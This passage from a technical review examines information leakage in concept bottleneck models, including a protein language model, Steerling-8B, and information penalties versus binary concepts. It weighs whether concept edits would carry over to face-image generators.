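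After training, predictions replace the true values, so the linear layer receives numbers it was not trained on, such as 0.83 for an organism whose label was always 0 or 1. The layer's output is proportional to its input, so small differences between predictions should have small effects. Ordinary prediction was not much worse. On 10,000 antibodies, the model with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 4.29 with its own concept predictions. Two conditional models of similar size, which received the true values of the calculated properties as input, scored 4.57 and 4.07. At 150 million parameters, the bottleneck model was somewhat worse than the conditional models, scoring 3.20 against 2.62 and 2.74.

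The argument does not cover the unlabelled channel, which is trained jointly with the linear layer and can hold a copy of any concept. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that some concept information can remain in this channel and that the model might then ignore the concept values.

Missing labels make such copies more likely. Many proteins lack labels for most of the concepts, and the program fills the gaps with default values. If a protein's organism has no label, the organism slot holds only a default value during training, so the linear layer can get information about the organism only from the unlabelled channel.

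For the 14 properties that can be calculated for every training protein, masking works against copying. The true value describes the whole chain, including the hidden part. Suppose 12 of a protein's 100 amino acids are aromatic, and 6 of those are among the 75 visible ones. A true aromaticity of 12% then implies that 6 of the 25 hidden amino acids are aromatic, a much higher share than in the visible part. The unlabelled channel can't supply this information because it is derived from the masked chain, so training pushes the linear layer to use the concept slot. Training an image generator creates no comparable pressure if its encoder processes the complete photograph.

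The steering test used only these 14 properties. For each one, the researchers took 10,000 proteins with very low values and 10,000 with very high values. They hid 5% of each protein, set the concept to its maximum or minimum, and had the model fill in the hidden parts. The bottleneck model moved the property about three times as far in the requested direction as the conditional models did. Its changes went in the right direction almost every time, compared with about half the time for random changes. When they edited water repellence and electric charge one after the other, both moved as requested in 94% of cases.

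The threefold gain is poor evidence for independent training, though, because the conditional models also learned from true concept values, so some other difference must explain it. In the bottleneck model, the concept values enter just before the output, where they are harder to ignore than among the inputs. The bottleneck model and one conditional model also hid the amino acids with the most influence on the concept, while the other conditional model hid amino acids at random. Hiding the most influential ones made edits about twice as effective.

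To raise aromaticity, the program hides the amino acids that lower it, and the model then computes the unlabelled channel from the remaining chain. This also removes part of what would oppose the edit, so a face edit that leaves the channel unchanged is a harder test.

Ismail and colleagues checked for side effects by recording how an edit to one property changed the other 13. These changes resembled the correlations between the properties in real proteins much more closely in the bottleneck model than in the conditional models. Some side effects are unavoidable because of chemistry. For example, adding W or Y raises both a protein's aromaticity and its ultraviolet absorption. It is therefore hard to tell which side effects come from leakage.

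Larger models had lower perplexity but did not steer better. The linear layer's weights are more useful for spotting steering failures. When the researchers deliberately scaled the aromaticity values badly, the weights from that concept to the amino acids stayed near zero, and editing the concept had no effect. A user could therefore check the weights to find a disconnected concept before trying to edit it.

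### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, presented Steerling-8B, a text model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. The model has 33,732 known concepts, with labels from an automatic annotator, and 101,196 unknown concepts, whose meanings emerge in training. Its concept layer splits the internal state h into three parts:

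h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ is the sum of the known concepts' embeddings, each multiplied by the concept's predicted probability, and û is the corresponding sum for the unknown concepts. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each part's contribution to every token's score can be calculated exactly.

The residual makes the three parts add up to the original state, so the layer doesn't restrict information in ordinary use. If a user changed a known concept's value and the model recalculated the residual, the residual would cancel the change and the text would stay the same. An edit therefore has an effect only if the model keeps the old residual, including any traces of the old concept. Training randomly switches off some of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it. In a smaller test model, removing the residual completely lowered accuracy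 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from about 36% to 31%, so Madsen and colleagues kept it.

Their method mixes true and predicted concept values. At first, the output layer always receives the true known concepts. The share of true values falls to one half during the first half of pretraining, then to zero during a shorter second stage called mid-training. The researchers worried that predicted values would let the token loss push extra information into the concepts, but they also expected a model trained only on true values to be unprepared for its own predictions.

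A comparison in the smaller model supports the first concern. The researchers had another language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept's embedding promotes most match the concept's name. The average was about 3.7 when half of the values stayed true and 2.6 when the share of true values fell to zero. Measures of general ability hardly changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. This is the closest the work comes to a leakage test, although it examines how the embeddings affect the output, not what the concept probabilities contain. In Steerling-8B itself, the later move to predicted values in mid-training did not lower the score (3.73 before, 3.77 after), perhaps because the embeddings had settled by then.

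An independence loss discourages overlap between known and unknown concepts. For N token positions and an internal state of d numbers, it is

‖Ûᵀ·K̂‖² / (d²·(N − 1))

where K̂ and Û contain the known and unknown parts at each position, after subtracting their averages. The loss is zero if no number in one part is correlated with any number in the other. Like the linear classifier of Sun and colleagues, it can miss nonlinear copies. It also depends on the size of the numbers, so halving every value in Û would cut it to a quarter without removing any information.

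Madsen and colleagues report that larger models separate known and unknown concepts more cleanly. During Steerling-8B's training, however, the separation got worse over time. The independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply as the model relied more on predicted concepts and worked with more heavily masked text. It was 1.91 after pretraining, fell to 1.55 after mid-training, and rose to 2.86 after the model learned to follow instructions.

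The forecasts from smaller models also conflict. One based on total computing power predicted 2.16 for the mid-trained model, so the actual 1.55 was better than expected. Another, which treated model size and the amount of text separately and fitted the smaller models more closely, predicted 0.62, so by that forecast the large model had much more overlap than expected.

The concept layer's share of the output rose to 89% by the end, but this share includes unknown concepts. If known concepts contributed 10%, unknown concepts 80% and the residual 10%, the share would be 90% even though the known concepts contributed very little.

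### Steering by adding a direction

To steer Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues do not overwrite a concept's value. They add the concept's embedding, scaled to a chosen strength, to the internal state at every masked position, in every network layer from a chosen one onwards. The concept layer then splits the changed state as usual. In a test on 72 concepts, another language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality:

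| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it considerably lowered quality. Even after mid-training, its combined score was no better than that of prompting the pretrained model with a description of the concept.

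In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which did not include steering by adding concept embeddings. The model's design helps explain why it needed such training. It detects a concept with one set of weights and writes it into the output with a separate embedding, and pretraining did not require that adding the embedding trigger the detector.

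Mid-training therefore included short practice phases on about 400 million tokens of text. One loss rewarded the detector for responding to the added embedding, and another rewarded words typical of the concept. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24. Most of the improvement in concept expression must have come from the rest of mid-training.

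These scores are weak evidence about leakage because they don't count changes to other concepts, and because the addition can alter the known part, the unknown part and the residual together. If the unknown part contains a copy of the concept, that copy might change along with the original. Steering could then work well in a model that fails when a user overwrites only the slot.

### What the decoder sees and what an edit changes

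| | Text model of Sun and colleagues | Protein model | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept values the decoder receives in training | Predicted | True, or a default if the label is missing | True at first, later a mixture, finally predicted |
| Method of separating the unlabelled channel | Linear classifier | Orthogonality loss | Penalty on correlation |
| What the user changes | All concept neurons | One concept value | The internal state, before the concept layer |
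| What happens to the unlabelled channel | Changes as the text grows | The model computes it from the chain with selected parts hidden | Can change at once |
| Side effects measured | None on other concepts | Changes in 13 other properties | None on other concepts |

In all three models, the unlabelled channel can change during or after an edit. If a face generator keeps this channel fixed, the channel cannot adjust when its stored copy of the old expression contradicts the requested smile. Good steering in text or proteins is therefore weak evidence that the same training would fix face edits. The contest used by Sun and colleagues is the most promising method to transfer, because a direct comparison showed its benefit and it acts on the channel itself.

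Another option is to update the channel deliberately. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this in models that predict labels. They describe the concepts and the unlabelled variables with one joint Gaussian distribution, so the model can work out which channel values usually accompany a new concept value. For a single concept c and a single unlabelled variable r, the standard rule for the new expected value of r is

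mean of r + (covariance of r and c / variance of c) × (new c − mean of c)

In the example where the smile is stored twice, the slot and its copy always agree, and both average zero if half of the faces smile. The ratio is 1, so changing the slot from −1 to +1 also moves the copy to +1, and the face smiles. Marcou and colleagues report that their model predicts better than competing models on several tasks with incomplete concept sets, and that interventions stay effective.

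A face editor would have to use this rule carefully. Because the rule follows covariance, it would miss nonlinear copies and also follow correlations that the user doesn't want. If smiling people in the training photographs had light hair more often than others, a request for a smile would lighten the hair, even without leakage in the smile slot.

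## Arguments against binary concepts as the remedy

The binary layer of Martínez-García and colleagues limits leakage because binary values can carry little extra information. Work on classifiers offers two arguments against this approach. The first is that continuous values are acceptable if training limits the information in them. The second is that some leakage is useful, because a short concept list leaves out much of what a model needs. None of the experiments behind these arguments used a generator, so applying them to face editing is an inference.

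### A penalty instead of rounding

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the usual training loss does not limit leakage at all. The concept loss is low whenever the value for "smiling" is enough to predict the smile, even if that value also contains other information. In the extreme case, the sign of a single number could show whether the person is smiling while its decimal places encode the rest of the photograph.

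The paper's minimal concept bottleneck model adds a maximum by also training in the opposite direction, so that the label has to predict the value. Every yes-or-no concept gets a target t of 3 if it is true and −3 if it is false. For each concept j, the encoder computes a number f_j(x) from the photograph and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Training then minimises

task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ_j ½·(f_j(x) − t_j)²

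where β and γ are weights. Suppose the encoder gives a smiling face 2.4 when the light comes from the left and 3.6 when it comes from the right. Both numbers clearly indicate a smile, so the concept loss is low. The new term adds 0.18 for each face, and it reaches zero only if the encoder gives both faces exactly 3.

Averaged over the photographs, this term is an upper bound on I(z_j; x | c_j), the information about the photograph that the noisy value z_j contains beyond its own concept label. The term therefore covers every kind of extra detail, whether or not it helps to predict the label, which is necessary for a limit on a generator.

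The penalty also makes interventions easier to define. In an ordinary model with logits, the value for "smiling" differs from one smiling face to the next, so there is no single correct value to set. Users usually work around this by setting the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". In the minimal model, every smile corresponds to the same distribution, a Gaussian centred on 3, so the user can set the value to 3 or draw it from that distribution. Both options give the rest of the model a value typical of those used in training, as a binary slot does.

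Another of the paper's objections to binary concepts is that binary models usually split a property with several possible values, such as hair colour, into separate yes-or-no concepts. In a small experiment with four classes, a model built this way often gave several classes a probability close to 1 at the same point. This problem comes from splitting the property, though, and a hard layer can avoid it by choosing exactly one value. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* already groups the logits this way, with one for each possible value of a property.

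### How the minimal model compares with hard concepts

The researchers withheld some properties from the concept list and measured how much the concept layer revealed about them. One test used pictures of computer-drawn rooms, each containing one object whose shape was the label. The named concepts were the object's colour and size. The withheld properties were the floor and wall colours, which were related to the label, and the orientation, which was not. The leakage scores below give the share of uncertainty about the withheld properties that the layer removed, beyond what the true concepts removed.

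| Model | Leakage: room colours | Leakage: orientation | Leakage: everyday photographs | Leakage: birds | Accuracy: shapes | Accuracy: birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 18.1% | 20.6% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 100.0% | 77.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 18.4% | 26.6% | 18.2% | 3.9% | 29.7% | 75.5% |
| Hard, stochastic | 21.8% | 21.7% | 18.3% | 3.6% | 29.7% | 73.5% |
| Minimal, low penalty | 2.5% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 100.0% | 78.3% |
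| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 2.8% | 32.2% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, high penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 30.1% | 73.5% |

The leakage scores are misleading when they make the hard models seem to leak as much as the soft one, because they describe continuous values that the hard models' label predictor never receives. The paper explains that hard models round these values just before predicting the label. Accuracy on shapes is a better guide to what the label predictor receives. The soft model identified every shape, while the hard models were right 29.7% of the time, about the same as the minimal model with the strictest penalty. Rounding therefore prevented the label predictor from using the extra information. The scores matter more to someone who reads the continuous values as explanations.

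Binary concepts can also make a model seem to leak less than it does. With a low penalty, the minimal model leaked almost no information about the room colours, yet it identified every shape. The concept values must have given the label predictor information about the shape itself, which the leakage score did not measure.

On everyday photographs, even the highest penalty barely reduced the leakage, perhaps partly because the concepts were hard to recognise, with an accuracy of about 85%. If the encoder can assign a concept a probability of only 83%, the value that minimises the penalty is 0.83 × 3 − 0.17 × 3 = 1.98. A clearer picture would get a higher value, so the value still varies among pictures with the same label.

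When the researchers corrected concepts on the everyday photographs and the birds, the minimal models with low and medium penalties made the fewest errors. Their lead over the hard models was clearest while some concepts were still uncorrected. On a set of animal photographs where there was already little leakage, all the models performed about equally well. But the low and medium penalties left more of the extra information, and on birds this gave the minimal models an advantage before any correction. The results therefore partly support the other challenge, that some leakage is useful.

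### A penalty on all the information in a concept

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise I(X; C), the total information that the concept values C hold about the input X. Their objective is to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β·I(X; C)

where Z is the model's internal state, Y is the label and β sets the strength of the penalty. The minimal model's penalty applies only to information beyond the concept's label, whereas this one counts the smile and the lighting alike. The other losses have to keep the smile in the value. In practice, the researchers make each concept value a Gaussian draw and estimate I(X; C) by comparing how likely the value is for its own picture with how likely it is across other pictures.

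The penalty was added to six kinds of classifier, including hard ones. Two scores measured the leakage, one for extra information about other concepts within single concept values and the other for information spread across the whole layer. Lower scores mean less leakage. The table gives both scores for the bird photographs, first with the full concept list and then without the half of the concepts that best predicted the species.

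| Model | Single values, all concepts | Single values, half removed | Whole layer, all concepts | Whole layer, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 4.7 | 16.3 | 66.3 | 78.4 |
| Soft, joint, with penalty | 2.0 | 13.2 | 62.3 | 72.9 |
| Hard, independent | 3.8 | 14.3 | 65.2 | 74.2 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 3.9 | 14.2 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| Hard, autoregressive, with penalty | 2.7 | 11.1 | 60.0 | 60.8 |

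With the full list of concepts, the penalised soft model scored better than the hard models on single values. With half of the concepts missing, it lost most of that advantage, and across the whole layer the autoregressive hard model leaked much less, even without a penalty. An image generator is closer to the case with missing concepts. The autoregressive model with a penalty had the lowest score in three of the four columns, so designers can combine a penalty with binary values. Parisini and colleagues found that scores of this kind can be well above zero even for hard models that don't leak, so small differences may mean little.

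The penalty also raised accuracy on birds, from 70.8% to 72.6% for the soft joint model and from 64.4% to 69.1% for the independent hard model. Galliamov and colleagues report that the penalised models' accuracy rose steadily as more concepts were corrected, while the ordinary soft joint model's accuracy fell partway through. The hard models started lower and gained little from the first few corrections. The penalty raised the soft joint model's average accuracy over the sequence of corrections from 54% to about 65%. But 65% is below the 72.6% that the penalised model reached with no corrections, which is hard to reconcile with a steady rise.

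It is also unclear why the method works. In the plain classifiers, the concept values held more information about the input with the penalty than without it, the opposite of the intended effect. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that models without the penalty discard useful information as well as irrelevant information. They tried six values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and found almost no difference in accuracy. The noise they add to the concept values could therefore account for some of the improvement.

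### How strong the penalty must be in a generator

The minimal model is the better candidate for a generator because its penalty applies only to extra information. The earlier example of a smile score that also records hair colour, again with invented numbers, shows how strong that penalty would have to be.

Suppose the encoder stores the hair colour by moving the smile value up by d for light hair and down by d for dark hair. The penalty is γ × d²/2. Because of the noise, the decoder can't detect a small shift reliably. With γ = 1 and d = 1, the penalty is 0.5 nats, and the smile value gives the decoder about 0.34 nats of information about the hair. With d = 0.1, the penalty is 0.005 nats, and the decoder gets slightly less than 0.005 nats of information. If the hair colour affects only one prediction, the penalty for storing it in the smile value always outweighs the benefit once γ reaches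 1.

If 100 pixels depend on the hair colour and the decoder predicts each one separately, the benefit is 100 times larger, and the leak lowers the total loss for any γ below 100. The classifiers needed weights of only 0.05 to 5. Still, above some γ the leak no longer lowers the total loss, whereas under the ordinary concept loss an encoder can keep reducing the penalty for a leak by using smaller differences between scores. With noise, smaller differences are less useful as well as less penalised.

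A binary slot needs no such adjustment. However many pixels depend on the hair, the slot can carry hair colour only by sometimes giving the wrong value for the smile. The two designs become more alike as the penalty gets stronger. For a concept that is easy to recognise, a fully successful penalty leaves a value of 3 or −3 plus noise unrelated to the picture, and the sign is wrong in only about 0.1% of draws. Such values are close to the noisy bits that Martínez-García and colleagues used in their earlier autoencoder. Hard concepts guarantee the limit on leakage, but a model with the penalty is easier to train and can express uncertainty.

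Neither design prevents the unlabelled channel from also encoding the smile. The minimal model has no such channel, but the paper suggests adding one in future work. The model's penalty would then restrict only the named slots.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues against trying to remove all leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage therefore has to give up accuracy. On bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts, an independently trained classifier, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the species. A model with 500 additional unlabelled neurons identified 73.3% and recognised the named concepts about equally well.

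The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let C be the true concepts, Y the label and X the input, and let R be the part of the layer that interventions leave unchanged. The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

This means that R contains everything in the input that helps predict the label and that the concepts leave out. The second condition, localisation, requires that the part of the layer overwritten by an intervention on a concept contain the information that this concept adds about the label:

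I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

Here C̄_i is the part that the user overwrites, R_i is the rest of that concept's representation, and Ĉ_−i and C_−i are the representations and true values of the other concepts. In the bird classifier, R might contain beak size if it isn't on the list of concepts, but "black wing" has to be in the part the user can change.

To encourage both conditions, the paper adds a training term that measures the task loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true label. If the label predictor is flexible enough and the interventions are localised, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising I(Y; R | C). The paper does not prove that the term encourages localisation, but argues that networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and that using the concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than also storing a copy elsewhere.

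In an experiment that supports this idea, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, picked 22 neurons, and trained the network with the extra term as if those neurons were concepts. The neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them improved the network's accuracy.

With the extra term, correcting concepts also strongly raised the accuracy of the model with 500 unlabelled neurons, whereas it hardly helped without the term. The term made the model use the concepts more like the independent classifier did. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same with the term and 2.0 without it, compared with 4.5 for two independent classifiers trained from different random starts.

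These results are a good argument for an unlabelled channel but a weaker one for soft concepts. The paper counts the channel's contents as leakage, so a model with strictly binary slots and a large channel could meet both of the paper's conditions. It lists a hard autoregressive model with a side channel among the models that leak and still respond well to corrections. Leakage inside a single soft value worked less well. On animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, soft models trained with the extra term were more accurate than the independent classifier at first, but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

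### When correcting some concepts does harm

Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show that the two conditions don't make interventions safe. Their proof uses a code like the one described earlier for smiles and hair colour, in which the channel records only whether two properties match.

Let C be a named concept and U a missing one, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to predict C + bU, with b > 1. The model's concept value Ĉ is wrong with probability p, and the channel records whether Ĉ and U differ. The label predictor can recover U by combining the two, so its prediction is off by only 1 when Ĉ is wrong. If a user corrects Ĉ but the channel stays the same, the predictor recovers the wrong U, and the error becomes b. With b = 10 and p = 1%, correcting the concept whenever it is wrong raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.00.

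Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency almost holds, because the channel is missing only 0.08 of the 1 bit it should contain. Reducing p makes this shortfall arbitrarily small, and increasing b makes the harm arbitrarily large. The concept and the channel are both already binary, so rounding would not help.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* had already conceded part of this point, stating that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee useful interventions, because the result also depends on how the label predictor uses them. The proof formalizes this gap, and the experiments test whether the extra training term closes it.

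On the bird photographs, the term made full corrections safe. Replacing all 50 concepts with their true values raised the loss by an average of 0.0198 without the term and lowered it by 0.0019 with it. Partial corrections still often did harm, as described earlier, but the share of harmful orders overstates the problem because Verghese and colleagues counted any increase in loss above 0.00000001 as harmful. The average worst increase was equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species by about 0.5%, for instance from 60% to 59.7%.

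The link with incomplete concept lists matters more for generators. The researchers trained each version of the model on 80 concept lists of the same size and estimated how much about the species each list left unexplained (60% to 86%). Less complete lists were associated with larger increases in loss and more frequent harmful orders of correction. In a simulation, giving the missing concepts more influence on the label also made harmful orders more common, but did not make the worst partial correction worse.

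Their additional penalty on harmful steps reduced this damage with little effect on accuracy, which was about 78% for all versions. All these experiments used soft concepts, so they don't show whether binary concepts would have made partial corrections safer or more harmful.

### Binary concepts with a binary channel

Marcou and colleagues combine binary concepts with the kind of leakage recommended in the defence. The joint Gaussian distribution described earlier covers the concepts and 20 unlabelled variables, and the label predictor receives both as randomly drawn 0s and 1s. Training includes the loss computed after correcting every concept and updating the unlabelled variables to match. The table gives accuracy with two short concept lists, before any corrections.

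| Model | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | Animals, 9 of 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, true concepts only | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary network, photograph only | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Hard, stochastic | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Binary concepts and binary channel | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The hard models without a channel lost a great deal of accuracy, as the defence predicts. Adding a channel of 20 binary variables recovered all the lost accuracy on birds and nearly all on animals. Incomplete concepts therefore justify adding a channel rather than making the concepts soft.

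The loss on corrected concepts also mattered more when the channel was larger. With 20 variables in the channel, the model responded to corrections even without this loss, though less strongly. With 500 variables and without the loss, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy on birds. With the loss, models with large and small channels responded about equally well, and accuracy on birds passed 90% once all the concepts were correct. Concept recognition was similar in every version, so the difference came from how the label predictor used the concepts.

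### What carries over to generators

A face generator needs extra information even more than a bird classifier does, which supports the defence of leakage. But most generators already have an unlabelled channel for the missing details, so restricting the named slots with binary values or a penalty need not reduce image quality much. The molecule generator of Balaji and colleagues apparently has no such channel. Removing the leakage without adding one would leave its decoder unable to distinguish most molecules.

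The training term from the defence is less likely to transfer to a generator. Its equivalent there would replace the predicted concepts with the true labels and require the decoder to reproduce the photograph. In the earlier example, the smile slot is always right and the channel contains a copy, so this replacement changes nothing. The decoder could still give the copy three times the weight of the slot, and a later edit would still fail.

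The term probably works so well on birds because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even when a marking is out of sight. The labels therefore contain information about the species that the photograph may not show. The 22 true concepts alone gave 84.9% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for a network that used the whole photograph, so a model trained with those labels can do better by relying on the concept slots. Marcou and colleagues found that the term made a smaller difference on the animals, where the photograph was more informative than the nine concepts. A face generator's encoder already has the photograph that the decoder must reproduce, so the label "smiling" usually adds no information.

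Hiding part of the photograph could restore that incentive. The protein model was similarly trained with some amino acids masked, while it received the true properties of the whole chain. A face generator could be trained with the mouth covered in the encoder's input, the true smile label supplied, and the decoder required to draw the complete face. The channel could then no longer copy the expression from the mouth, although the eyes and cheeks might still reveal it.

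Harm from partial interventions is a greater concern for generators than for classifiers. A classifier's user can in principle correct every concept, but someone editing a face usually changes one and wants the rest to stay the same. If less complete concept lists make partial changes riskier, as they did for birds, faces should be among the harder cases. However, the size of the effect in classifiers is a poor guide to its size in pictures, because a small change in the probability of a species is not comparable to an unwanted change of hair colour.

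Updating the channel after an edit, as Marcou and colleagues do, addresses this problem more directly. But the method may have less effect than the earlier calculation with two copies of the smile suggests. That calculation used the covariance across all faces, where the slot and its copy always change together. The classifier predicts a separate covariance for each photograph. If a face is clearly not smiling, the model may predict both values with certainty and almost no covariance between them, so changing one would leave the other unchanged. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. One of their training terms also favours weak links between variables, which could reduce the updates further.
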